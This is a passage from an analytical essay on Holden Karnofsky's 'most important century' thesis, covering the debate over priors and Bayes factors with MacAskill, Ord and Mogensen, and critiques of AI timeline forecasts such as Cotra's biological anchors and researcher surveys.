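Separating the two senses does answer another of Becker-Kahn's questions. Karnofsky writes that settling the galaxy in 100,000 years and settling it much sooner are the same "in the scheme of things". Becker-Kahn asks how the argument can depend on the technology to do this if it doesn't matter which of the next thousand centuries the technology arrives in. This century could be the most important in the human sense without that technology, since people could lose control of events without anyone leaving the solar system. Only the galactic sense requires it,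 along with the further claim that this century decides which values the settlers carry.

### Two attempts at a precise definition

Philosophers have proposed measures of importance that could fill the gap. Kahane argues in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that a thing is important to the degree that it changes the overall value of some domain, compared with other things in that domain. A slip of the tongue that offends a client may matter greatly to a career but hardly at all to a country. On this view, Ben Jonson would also have been a more important playwright if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's work and influence had been the same.

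On this account, both of Karnofsky's senses rank centuries by the difference they make, one in the domain of humanity's future and the other in the domain of the galaxy. Nobody can therefore establish that this century is the most important by studying it alone. Even a century full of extraordinary events would be less important than a later one that made a much larger difference.

Kahane holds that important things deserve attention and concern in proportion to their importance, but his measure of importance does not depend on what anyone knew. If the hunter-gatherer's crossing made a vast difference to the value of later history, it was vastly important. His account therefore ranks centuries by how pivotal they were. Someone deciding how to act also needs to know what opportunities there are.

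MacAskill's definition includes opportunity and knowledge but has its own flaw. He tests the claim that people today are among the most influential out of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. Mogensen points out that this claim can be true only if humanity survives for a very long time. Anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that the present is decisive because survival is in doubt. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, which is compatible with a serious chance that there will be none.

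### Whether every present is the most important time

Another objection is that every century could be called the most important, because each generation's actions affect everyone who comes later and can change the entire remaining future. This would make the claim about our century uninformative rather than false.

If we judge a period strictly by how much later events depend on it, the time of the earliest humans matters more than the present, because no later century would have happened without them. The present ranks first only among the times that people can still affect.

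Karnofsky answers in a footnote on Cold Takes that earlier generations' effects on the transition were far less predictable. Suppose a traveller in 1600 takes one road rather than another, which changes who meets whom, and four centuries later the world contains entirely different people. Her choice was about as likely to make the world better as worse, so its expected value was close to zero. Someone who can raise the chance of a good transition from 50% to 51% does far more good in expectation.

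This reply works for most past actions, but some early actions had lasting effects in roughly the direction people intended. MacAskill suggests that the period when the world religions formed may have been particularly influential. Closeness to the transition is also a matter of degree. If PASTA arrived in 2040, the people who designed the first electronic computers and the post-war international order would have acted within a hundred years of it. Karnofsky's reply works only if effects become much easier to predict as the transition approaches. That is plausible for decisions about particular AI systems, but he supports the claim only with a footnote, which is too little given how much his reply depends on it.

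### Bacteria, animals and digital people

The Cold Takes post also imagines a series of creatures who each claim to live at a special time, and Karnofsky says they could all be right. The first bacteria might have claimed the most important five-billion-year period, because bacteria would evolve into complex animals during it. The first complex animals might have claimed the most important eon, because humans would emerge in it, and someone living through the Scientific Revolution might have claimed the most important millennium. A digital person in 2080 might claim the most important decade, which could feel as long to her as a century feels to us. More advanced digital people might later claim the most important day.

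Periods of different lengths could each be the most important, because each is compared only with others of the same length and the shorter periods can fall inside the longer ones. The present is part of the five billion years of bacteria, the eon of animals, and the millennium that began with modern science.

However, the example works only if "most important" means pivotal, because bacteria and the first animals could not steer their evolution. The sequence illustrates Karnofsky's claim that history has been speeding up, but it does not show that anyone in it had an unusual opportunity to do good.

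It also shows that the 22nd century might be more important than this one if the digital people's most important day came after 2100. His title is literally true only if later upheavals either happen before this century ends or matter less because this century has already determined their outcome.

A century can be decisive without every year in it being a good time to act. If the decisive decade were the 2080s, a donor in 2026 might still do best to save for fifty years. MacAskill therefore tests a bolder claim than Parfit's, which was about the next few centuries. He asks whether people alive today are more influential than those who will live after them. He adds that the answer varies from person to person, since a farmer in the Central African Republic may lack access to the opportunities that make a time influential.

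### "Most important" or "enormously important"

Karnofsky says he meant the title largely as a wake-up call. He writes on Cold Takes that he would still think the general idea of the series "importantly right" even if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now, or if our world turned out to be a computer simulation.

Becker-Kahn objects that this lets Karnofsky keep using the phrase without ever having to establish his main claim. *Call to vigilance*, which closes the Cold Takes series, refers to future actions that "help make the best of the most important century". An August 2025 podcast interview with Karnofsky still had the phrase as its title, although the host may have chosen it.

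The fallback succeeds for the rival Karnofsky names, a century five billion years from now. Even if that century is more important, it gives people today no reason to act differently, because they can't help anyone that far in the future. The fallback keeps his claims that PASTA may arrive this century and quickly lead to an unfamiliar world, and that people should prepare for it.

MacAskill points out that someone who accepts Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence cannot also say that the present is merely one of several enormously influential times. The same applies to Karnofsky's galactic sense of "most important", because a century that fixed the galaxy's values for billions of years would leave little for later centuries to decide. A reader who thinks a later century will probably matter more must therefore think lock-in this century less likely. Karnofsky can accept this,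 since he believes most of his case would hold without lock-in.

In a forum discussion of an animated version of the Cold Takes series, one reader asked whether people's choices would change if this were only the 17th most important century. Another replied that the ranking would affect whether to spend charitable money now or invest it for later. The first reader doubted that anyone could plan this way, because there are no older versions of humanity to learn from and so no way to forecast which century will need the money most.

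This century's rank matters less than which centuries rank above it. If it ranked seventeenth, and the sixteen more important centuries were all in the past or millions of years ahead, nobody would have to change any plans. But if one of the sixteen were the 22nd century, MacAskill would advise altruists to pass resources on to it.

Even if this is the most important century, a donor might do more good by saving money for a later one. Savings that earn 5% a year grow about 130-fold in a century, which could outweigh the benefit of spending now even if this century were ten times as influential as any other.

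Governments and AI companies, by contrast, cannot leave a decision about a system that exists in 2026 to the people of 2126. They need to know how much depends on the decision and which option is better, and they learn as much about that from "enormously important" as from "most important". In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill himself finds it plausible that altruists should put significant resources into the work that would be best if the hypothesis were true, whether they give it a 30% chance or only 0.1%. He expects the probability to affect mainly how they divide their resources between reducing existential risk now and saving or recruiting for a later time.

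## How strong the evidence would have to be

Whether someone gives the hypothesis a 30% chance or a 0.1% chance depends largely on their prior, the probability they give a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. The strength of that evidence is its Bayes factor, how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. For example, a claim with a 1% prior has odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%.

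MacAskill argues that the prior for the hypothesis is so small that no argument offered so far could make it likely. If he is right, a sceptic can reject the hypothesis without first finding the faulty step in the arguments for it.

### The base-rate argument

MacAskill sets the prior with a rule that Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. Under this rule, people reason as if they were randomly chosen from their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among. Someone who knew only that she lived in Scotland would put her chance of being one of its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. In the same way, if n people will ever live, the prior probability of being among the m most influential is m/n.

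For humanity as a whole, n could be enormous. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years with only a billion people per century, ten thousand trillion people are still to come. Settling a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars at the same density would raise the number to a trillion trillion. A person's chance of being among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion. MacAskill's argument also works with far smaller numbers. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million, about the same as winning a lottery.

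Raising the probability from one in a hundred million to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. (The formula in his footnote gives posterior odds, but his figures make sense only on the standard definition of a Bayes factor.) By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians conventionally call 100 "decisive". The case for the hypothesis rests on informal arguments about the future, without data or well-understood mechanisms, and in 2020 few outsiders had examined it closely. MacAskill sees no reason to treat such arguments as three million times stronger than a barely significant trial.

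Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 million must turn up no more than once in ten million cases where the claim is false. Everyday evidence can be this strong. A lottery winner who reads her number in the newspaper has such evidence, because newspapers hardly ever misprint the result so that it matches a particular losing ticket. But arguments about the distant future go wrong far more often than once in ten million times.

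The self-sampling assumption also underlies the Doomsday argument that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise people alive now would be implausibly early. MacAskill does not rely on that argument. He also accepts the self-indication assumption, which favours possible worlds with more observers and cancels the Doomsday argument. Even if a vast future were certain, he would ask why the most influential people should be the ones alive today.

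### Why MacAskill calls the claim "fishy"

Unlikely things happen constantly. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet someone who deals the pack face up can be confident of the order she sees. If the cards came out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit, she would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that order as any other, but MacAskill calls such a result "fishy" because it would be likely under another plausible explanation.

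Someone who concludes that she lives at the most influential time in history may instead have reasoned badly. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1% chance that her reasoning about the far future is unreliable, and that unreliable reasoning would lead to this conclusion one time in a hundred. The chance of reaching it by mistake is then 1 in 10,000. If the prior probability that she lives at the most influential time is one in a hundred million, she is 10,000 times more likely to be mistaken than right.

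MacAskill names several sources of error. People notice the events around them more easily than past or future ones. Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, called the chance to conquer the rival states "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Qin did unify China, so the opportunity was real. Those who want more action against extinction, including MacAskill, also have a motive to believe the risk is high. People have often exaggerated the dangers of new technology, such as trains and bicycles, although MacAskill admits that these examples are anecdotes and would like someone to study the record properly.

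*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* supposes that in just one of the past hundred centuries, people had strong-looking but misleading evidence that theirs was the decisive time. It calls this assumption conservative, given the founding of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars. The false-positive rate is then 1%, so the Bayes factor is at most 100, enough to raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

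This estimate depends on how one describes the evidence. Many generations have had reason to think they lived at a turning point, but none before the computer age had reason to expect machines that could take over scientific research. Karnofsky can therefore claim a lower false-positive rate. But this defence is easy to abuse, because every era is unique if described in enough detail. The feature that sets a period apart must be one that people could accept as making a period influential before they knew which period had it.

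In the 2019 post, MacAskill also suggests a stranger explanation: future historians might run many computer simulations of the most influential period, so someone who seems to live in it may be in a simulation, where preventing extinction would probably matter much less. He prefers the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments are weak. One commenter replied that simulations need not change the priorities. If people at the decisive time could affect 10⁶⁰ future lives, and their own lives were simulated 10⁵⁰ times, nearly all their influence would still come from the unsimulated originals.

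### Karnofsky's own numbers

Karnofsky, who long shared this doubt, gives a version of the base-rate argument. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, a random century has a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of being the most important. But he thinks civilisation could last for billions of years, or tens of millions of centuries, which would put the prior probability below 1 in 10 million.

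Starting from a prior of 1 in 10 million, he needs a Bayes factor of about 1.8 million to reach his 15% estimate for the galactic sense of "most important", and about 4.3 million to reach his 30% estimate for the human sense. That is nearly as strong as the evidence MacAskill demands.

However, Karnofsky's claim is about a century, while MacAskill's is about whether "you and I" are among the million most influential people. Even if all of those million people lived this century, along with ten billion others, a random person alive now would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of them. Some of the evidence MacAskill asks for is therefore easy to find. A donor who knows about the risks from AI and can pay for work on them already has good reason to think she is better placed than most of her contemporaries.

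### What changes if humanity may die out

MacAskill gets his prior of one in a million trillion by assuming that a trillion trillion people will come after us. Mogensen proposes requiring only that the expected future population be astronomical. The prior must then also account for the chance that few or no people come after us.

Let N be the future population in millions, counting people alive now. If N were known to equal n, the self-sampling assumption would give each person a 1/n chance of being among the million most influential. When N is uncertain, the prior is an average of these chances, weighted by the probability of each population size:

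Pr(among the million most influential) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N).

The calculation should use E(1/N), the average of 1/N over the possible population sizes, rather than 1/E(N). E(1/N) can be far larger, because it depends mostly on the small values of N, whereas E(N) depends mostly on the large ones.

Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. N would then be 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, to the prior. If a trillion trillion people follow in the other 90% of cases, 1/E(N) is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸. The correct prior is thus thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion, and about 1,300 times higher than MacAskill's more cautious figure of one in a hundred million.

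Raising Mogensen's prior to 10% would still require a Bayes factor of about 8,600. More importantly, nearly all of the prior comes from possible worlds in which humanity is about to end. People in those worlds rank high in influence because there are few others to compare them with, and they may have no way to prevent the end. In worlds where a trillion trillion people do follow, the chance of being among the million most influential is still one in a million trillion.

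In March 2020, MacAskill corrected how he had stated the prior in his 2019 post. He wrote that if civilisation lasts for n centuries, the chance that this one is the most influential is 1/n, so the overall prior depends on how long civilisation may last. He then focused on the combined claim that this century is the most influential and that an enormous future lies ahead. People who think humanity is in a time of perils need this claim, because they expect both parts to be true if people act wisely.

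Mogensen's reply therefore defends the belief that extinction may be near and that preventing it may be urgent, since a low prior that assumes survival cannot refute that belief. The reply does not defend the further belief that a very long and safe future will follow the present danger. The combination of present danger and lasting safety afterwards still needs its own evidence, and Thorstad questions that same combination.

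Mogensen also considers whether comparing the present with the past would strengthen the base-rate argument. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. He sets this comparison aside because donors today can only pass money forward in time and because MacAskill thinks the present is more influential than any earlier time. Under the self-sampling assumption, that claim also has a low prior, and MacAskill relies on it in his inductive argument that influence will keep growing because it has grown so far.

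### Ord's prior and the advantage of being early

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord argues that a prior should give earlier centuries more weight than later ones. Extinction or lock-in can happen only once. If each century has the same chance of such an event, provided none has happened yet, the event is more likely to come early than late.

Nobody knows what that chance is. Ord starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every value from zero to one as equally likely. After n centuries without the event, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it happens in the next century. He prefers a Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near zero and one and leads to 1/(2n + 2). Since *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, the chance for this century is roughly 1 in 2,000 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 under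 the Jeffreys prior.

Ord then measures history by the number of people who have lived. He estimates that about a twentieth of them are alive now, so the coming century counts as about a twentieth of history so far. The two rules then give about 5% and 2.5%. Another commenter noted that counting the total years people have lived, instead of the number of people, would raise the fraction to between a fourteenth and a seventh.

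MacAskill objects that the same method fails for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. If there will be exactly three people, one of them must be the most influential, but under Laplace's rule their chances add up to only three-quarters. The result also depends on whether one starts counting with the information age, the first humans or the first mammals.

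Ord answers that he would not use his prior for strength or beauty, since one strong person does not prevent a stronger one from being born later, whereas an early extinction prevents everything after it. He thinks MacAskill's prior is implausible because it implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century. But MacAskill's prior is for influence, and a lock-in event could be likely this century even if nobody alive could affect it.

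Ord's prior also makes humanity's actual past unlikely. Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that humanity would have lived through 2,000 centuries without such an event, and Ord concedes that this reflects poorly on the prior. Dividing history into twenty groups of equal population instead raises the chance to 1 in 21, but only because the unit has changed.

By the end of the exchange, MacAskill had granted that if people are unsure how to set the prior, models that favour early people will largely outweigh his uniform one. Ord had agreed that averaging over many possible priors, and then accounting for humanity's long history without lock-in, could greatly reduce or remove the advantage he claimed for his own prior. But his weaker point still holds, which is that if the prior falls over time at some unknown rate, nobody can show from the prior alone that the hypothesis is hopeless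 or that it is likely.

One commenter proposed a compromise, averaging over several simple models of how influence changes over time. Taking into account that causes come before effects, he put about a 2% chance on the decisive moment falling within the next ten centuries, an average of 0.2% per century.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, emphasised in his response to MacAskill that people today are extremely early if humanity has billions of years ahead of it. Karnofsky relies on the same point. A random member of a civilisation of a trillion trillion people would almost certainly not be among the first 200 billion, but people alive now know that they are. If the million most influential people all lived among those first 200 billion, a random member of that early group would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of being one of them, however large the future turned out to be.

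The strength of this reply depends on how much influence is concentrated at the beginning. MacAskill notes that having more people after you makes little difference, because the first person has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person. For influence to be concentrated early, early people must have some further advantage, such as the power to decide whether the rest will live. One commenter on the 2019 post also found it suspicious that anyone would live so early. Perhaps the future is short, or early people have less influence than they think.

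### Whether the present stands out from the next few millennia

Karnofsky derives a prior of about 1 in 1,000 from how early in humanity's history we live. He thinks it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable galactic civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that it will do so within the next 100 centuries. Either way, an average century in the period has about a 0.1% chance of being the one that matters most for the launch.

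MacAskill reaches a similar figure by considering economic growth. Growth as fast as today's cannot continue for 10,000 years, so anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the present 10,000-year period. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, that is again 0.1% per century. The two men disagree much less about the prior than their opening figures suggest.

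To single out this century, however, growth would have to be much faster now than in the centuries to come. MacAskill links growth to influence by arguing that a fast-growing civilisation works through the possible technologies more quickly and is more likely to reach a critical one. A century of growth at today's world rate of about 3.5% a year contains five doublings of world output, while a later century at 2% would contain nearly three. If each doubling were equally likely to bring the decisive invention, this century would be only about 1.7 times as likely to be decisive as the later one.

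A growth explosion would change the result, because one century could then contain most of the doublings that will ever occur. But Karnofsky's case for PASTA is meant to establish that such an explosion will happen, so it cannot also be part of the prior. MacAskill adds that rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable, which could leave people who care about the distant future with less influence than they would have when change is slower.

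Living on a single planet is even less specific to this century, since humanity may do so for thousands of years. The extra danger from having everyone in one place may also be small. MacAskill puts the natural risk of a major asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million per year, and like Thorstad he doubts that settling space would give much protection from a hostile superintelligence.

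Comparing this century only with others in the next thousand years, about as far ahead as donors can send resources, helps Karnofsky more. If each of the ten centuries is equally likely to be the most important, the prior for this one is 10%. MacAskill replies that, of everyone who will live in the next thousand years, people alive today are still unlikely to be the ones who can do the most good per unit of resources. His reply has some force, but ordinary arguments can easily provide enough evidence to overcome a 10% prior.

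| Starting point | Prior for this century | Bayes factor to reach 15% | Bayes factor to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten million equal centuries | 0.00001% | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
| Karnofsky, after allowing for earliness | 0.1% | 180 | 430 |
| Commenter's average of simple models | 0.2% | 90 | 210 |
| Ord's Jeffreys prior, counting people | 2.5% | 7 | 17 |
| Ord's version of Laplace's rule, counting people | 5% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
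| One of the next ten centuries | 10% | 1.6 | 3.9 |

The rows do not all describe the same claim. Ord's priors are for a pivotal event, whether or not anyone can influence it, and the last row leaves out everything beyond the next thousand years.

### The burden of proof

Karnofsky says the gap is still about a hundredfold after allowing for earliness. In the table it is 180- to 430-fold, which is more than statisticians require for "decisive" evidence. In his essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky tries to close the gap by considering AI separately. He suggests that people who find a claim too wild to believe usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look unlikely. For example, most start-ups do not become the next Google, whatever their founders expect.

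For AI, the obvious comparison is with the decades of failed attempts to build a machine as capable as a person. An Open Philanthropy report on "semi-informative priors" starts from little more than how long people have been trying, how much they have invested and their lack of success by 2021. The field began only in 1956, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made, and success in them is more likely than it would be after thousands of years of failure. The report's best guess is a 20% chance of such a machine by 2100, within a range of 5% to 35%.

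If the chance of such AI is 20%, little of the original burden of proof seems to remain. Moving from 20% to Karnofsky's estimate of two-thirds takes a Bayes factor of only 8. If his later estimates are also right, a 20% chance of such AI implies a 10% chance that this century is the most important for humanity, and a 5% chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy.

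The base-rate argument counts mostly against Karnofsky's estimates of what will happen after transformative AI is built. The number of centuries in humanity's future has no obvious bearing on when researchers will build a particular machine, but it does bear on whether that machine will settle everything that follows. A sceptic could accept all Karnofsky's dates and still dispute his two estimates of one-half, one for the end of human predominance and one for a stable galactic civilisation. Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, finds it plausible that AI will reach a level that earlier generations would have thought magical without soon exceeding people's ability to adapt.

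The suspicion that believers are fooling themselves is harder to answer with a calculation. Karnofsky acknowledges that people throughout history have claimed that the stakes of their own causes were enormous, and that most of them must have been wrong. He tells readers to ask whether his claim has better arguments or more trustworthy supporters than those earlier claims had. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the kind of judgement that MacAskill considers unreliable on this subject.

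Spencer Becker-Kahn objects that Karnofsky's essay uses uncertainty as support for its forecast. Karnofsky writes that people should be open to revolutionary changes over several decades, and that given this openness, a well-researched forecast can be credible even if it involves a lot of guesswork. Becker-Kahn replies that uncertainty about the date also means transformative AI may arrive much later than expected, so anyone who says it will probably come by 2100 needs especially strong reasons for that upper limit.

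Becker-Kahn also argues that the ways in which the present is special can raise the probability of transformative AI only if someone shows that they are connected to it. Karnofsky points out that growth is unusually fast but doesn't show that fast-growing centuries are more likely to produce such AI. Becker-Kahn adds that details such as digital people and galactic settlement make the story feel more convincing, even though each further event it requires makes it less probable.

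Becker-Kahn is right that uncertainty cannot justify a forecast as high as two-thirds. But it can justify rejecting a forecast of one in a million, since someone who admits to knowing little about the next 80 years cannot be nearly certain that no upheaval will come in that time. The report on semi-informative priors also makes the kind of connection he asks for, by linking the chance of success to how recently AI research began. It makes no such connection for the end of human control or for lock-in.

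Philip Trammell argues that sceptics should be taken seriously even when each of their objections seems to fail. He imagines a claim supported by a long series of inexact steps, each fairly plausible, where most people who try to follow the argument give up at some random step. Believers feel secure because almost everyone who knows the reply to a given sceptic's objection thinks the objection is wrong. But the number of people who gave up is still evidence against the conclusion.

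Suppose an argument has ten steps and a tenth of the remaining readers reject it at each one. Only 35% of the original readers will accept the conclusion. A believer who takes the objections one at a time will find that a large majority of the readers who reach each step agree with her, and will never notice that most readers reject the conclusion. Becker-Kahn says he is one of the sceptics Trammell describes.

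How much weight a reader's rejection of the argument deserves depends on the reason for it. Someone who stops reading because the subject is unfamiliar or sounds like science fiction provides weaker evidence than someone who has studied the step she rejects. Objections may also share a cause, such as a dislike of forecasts in general, and then a thousand of them may count for little more than one. Karnofsky does not claim that the whole argument is likely to succeed. If readers gave each of his five steps an 80% probability, they would give the whole argument about 33%, close to his own estimate of the chance that this is the most important century for humanity. Widespread disbelief is therefore much stronger evidence against near-certainty in the conclusion than against Karnofsky's 15% to 30%.

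## When transformative AI will arrive

Karnofsky's estimate of a 15% to 30% chance starts from his forecast that PASTA, AI able to do all the work of research, has about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. He made the forecast in 2021, using a calculation of the computing power such AI would need, a rule for how quickly young research fields succeed, and surveys of AI researchers. Some critics thought he had too little evidence to support his dates, and others thought the dates were too late. Five years later, researchers can check some of his assumptions but not yet the forecast itself.

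### How Karnofsky reached his dates

Karnofsky relied most on *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a neural network larger than a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do. Training adjusts the network's many internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes examples.

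Cotra began with the size of the network. Karnofsky explains that she treated each parameter as the counterpart of a synapse, a connection between brain cells. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters, less than 0.2% as many. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would need to be about ten times as large as a brain, in case engineers design less efficiently than evolution did.

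Cotra then estimated how much computation training would take. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, cites figures of 10¹⁶ operations per second to run such a network and 10¹³ rounds of practice to train it. If each round takes one second of thought, training needs 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations, about a million times as many as GPT-3 needed. If each round takes a day, the total is nearly 10³⁴. Nobody knew how long the rounds would have to be, so Cotra considered tasks lasting from seconds to years. A network that learns to write a good next sentence might be able to write a whole essay without practising on whole essays, but a research project may not break into short steps so easily.

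At 2021 prices, the most demanding version would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected the cost to fall as chips became cheaper and researchers found more efficient methods. She also expected AI companies to eventually spend $1 trillion or more on training large models. Her forecast is the date when she expected that spending to cover the cost.

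She repeated the calculation with other biological comparisons. The most extreme version assumed that developers would need as many computations as all animals in history have performed, and it still gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Averaging the versions, she put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by the early 2050s and about 80% by 2100.

Tom Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" bases its estimates only on the history of effort and failure in AI research, without comparisons to the brain. Each year of failure lowers the estimated chance of success in the next. Suppose the field's founders had a 1 in 300 chance of succeeding in their first year. After 65 years of failure, the chance for the following year would be 1 in 365. Combining the yearly chances gives about a 4% chance of success by 2036 and 18% by 2100. Davidson's own figures are higher,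 especially for the near future, because AI research is growing and each coming year will contain more effort than the last.

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, sets these estimates beside a survey of AI researchers.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
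| Davidson's priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Karnofsky's forecast is close to Cotra's and the survey's. He used Davidson's figures to argue that the starting probability was not tiny, and did not average them into his forecast. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a review written as a fault-finding exercise, concludes that his numbers are reasonable given the reports behind them. Other models would have given him different numbers. Epoch AI later compared several, whose estimates for 2100 ranged from 15% to 88%, with a weighted average of 54%.

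In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky uses Cotra's report to decide which probabilities of transformative AI would be hard to defend. For its arrival by 2036, these are anything below 10% or above 50%, and for its arrival by 2060, anything below 25% or above 75%. He does not think her method can identify the year. He accepts that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training she describes, and that computing power is probably not the only obstacle. His own estimate of 50% by 2060 is a judgement. He would be "mildly surprised" if such AI had not arrived by then, which on most subjects he would translate as 60% to 65%, but he lowered the figure because such an unusual claim carries a burden of proof.

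### How much brains and surveys can reveal

Forecasters had compared computers with brains before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to match that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

Yudkowsky thinks Cotra repeated Moravec's mistake of predicting when AI will arrive from the computing power of the brain. He argues that the computing power AI needs depends on how much its builders know, and nobody can plot the growth of that knowledge on a graph. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI's arrival from the date when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Moravec counted only the computation needed to run a brain, and Cotra corrected this by adding the computation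 needed to train one. Yudkowsky thinks she was still comparing resources that brains and machines use in entirely different ways. He also noted that her median estimate was thirty years away, and that forecasters have long joked that human-level AI is always thirty years away.

The comparison with watts is a little unfair to Cotra. By 2020 there was good evidence that neural networks improve steadily as developers train them with more computation, and Moravec had no comparable evidence. But this evidence gives little indication of how much computation it would take to train a network that can do research, and Cotra could estimate that only by comparison with the brain.

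Other critics doubt that any amount of trial and error will produce real reasoning. Karnofsky replies that "true understanding" may just be very good pattern recognition, and that people who make this objection have not managed to predict which tasks AI would fail at. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have said that AI still needs several research breakthroughs. Even if they are right, Karnofsky's dates are too early only if the breakthroughs take many decades. A more practical obstacle is that training requires millions of attempts at a task, which may be very hard to set up for something like running a laboratory.

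Surveys have a different weakness, in that the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. Machines that could do every task could do every occupation, so the 69-year gap can't reflect a considered view of the technology. The forecast for tasks was also about 12 years earlier than in 2022, when Epoch AI recorded a median of 2059.

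Karnofsky himself saw signs that AI researchers were not thinking very hard about when transformative AI will arrive. He compares relying on them to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, because building a technology and forecasting its progress are different skills. Their forecasts of nearer events are also difficult to score. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an Asterisk article that grades these forecasts for 32 specific milestones, calls it hard and subjective to say when AI first reached one. Surveys do show that many people in the field consider transformative AI possible within decades, but they are poor evidence for choosing between a 50% and an 80% chance that it arrives by 2100.

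### Why some critics thought the dates too late

Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Knowledge mostly accumulates, so the computation needed to build AI should keep falling, and researchers actively look for methods that need less of it. If brute-force training would not succeed until 2050, someone would probably find a better method in the thirty years before then.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a dialogue, in which an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy objects that an estimate cannot be both uninformative and too late. Yudkowsky grants that the objection has some merit, but he bases the two claims on different grounds. He says that Cotra's method reveals almost nothing about when AI will arrive, and that he expects it earlier because of his own view of the field. The claim that the estimate is too late therefore rests on his judgement, and a reader who trusts neither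 forecaster has no reason to move the date in either direction.

In 2022, Cotra shortened her own timeline, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, and that developers could train it on fairly short tasks. Neural networks had also kept improving with scale, and she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

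The revision raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, but her probability for 2050 only from 50% to 60%. She doubted that spending on training, which was growing quickly from a low base, could keep growing that fast into the 2040s, so she expected progress to slow if transformative AI had not arrived by then. Some readers thought this slowdown was too abrupt, since her numbers implied a 3.75% chance of arrival per year in the late 2030s but only 1% per year in the 2040s.

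### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened since. She was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would become cheaper. Her main error was to underestimate algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers get the same result with less computation. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, but data that Epoch AI collected for 2020 to 2025 suggest about 200%.

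Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this number than on any other. She based it mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She chose a lower figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities that transformative AI would need. Alexander explains that this adjustment went the wrong way because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that old task, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve.

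Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better methods) would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. If AI able to do research needs 10¹² times the effective computation that went into GPT-3, reaching that amount would take about 22 years from 2020 at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. John Crox made a similar check of a 2023 model by Davidson and found that correcting the inputs moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

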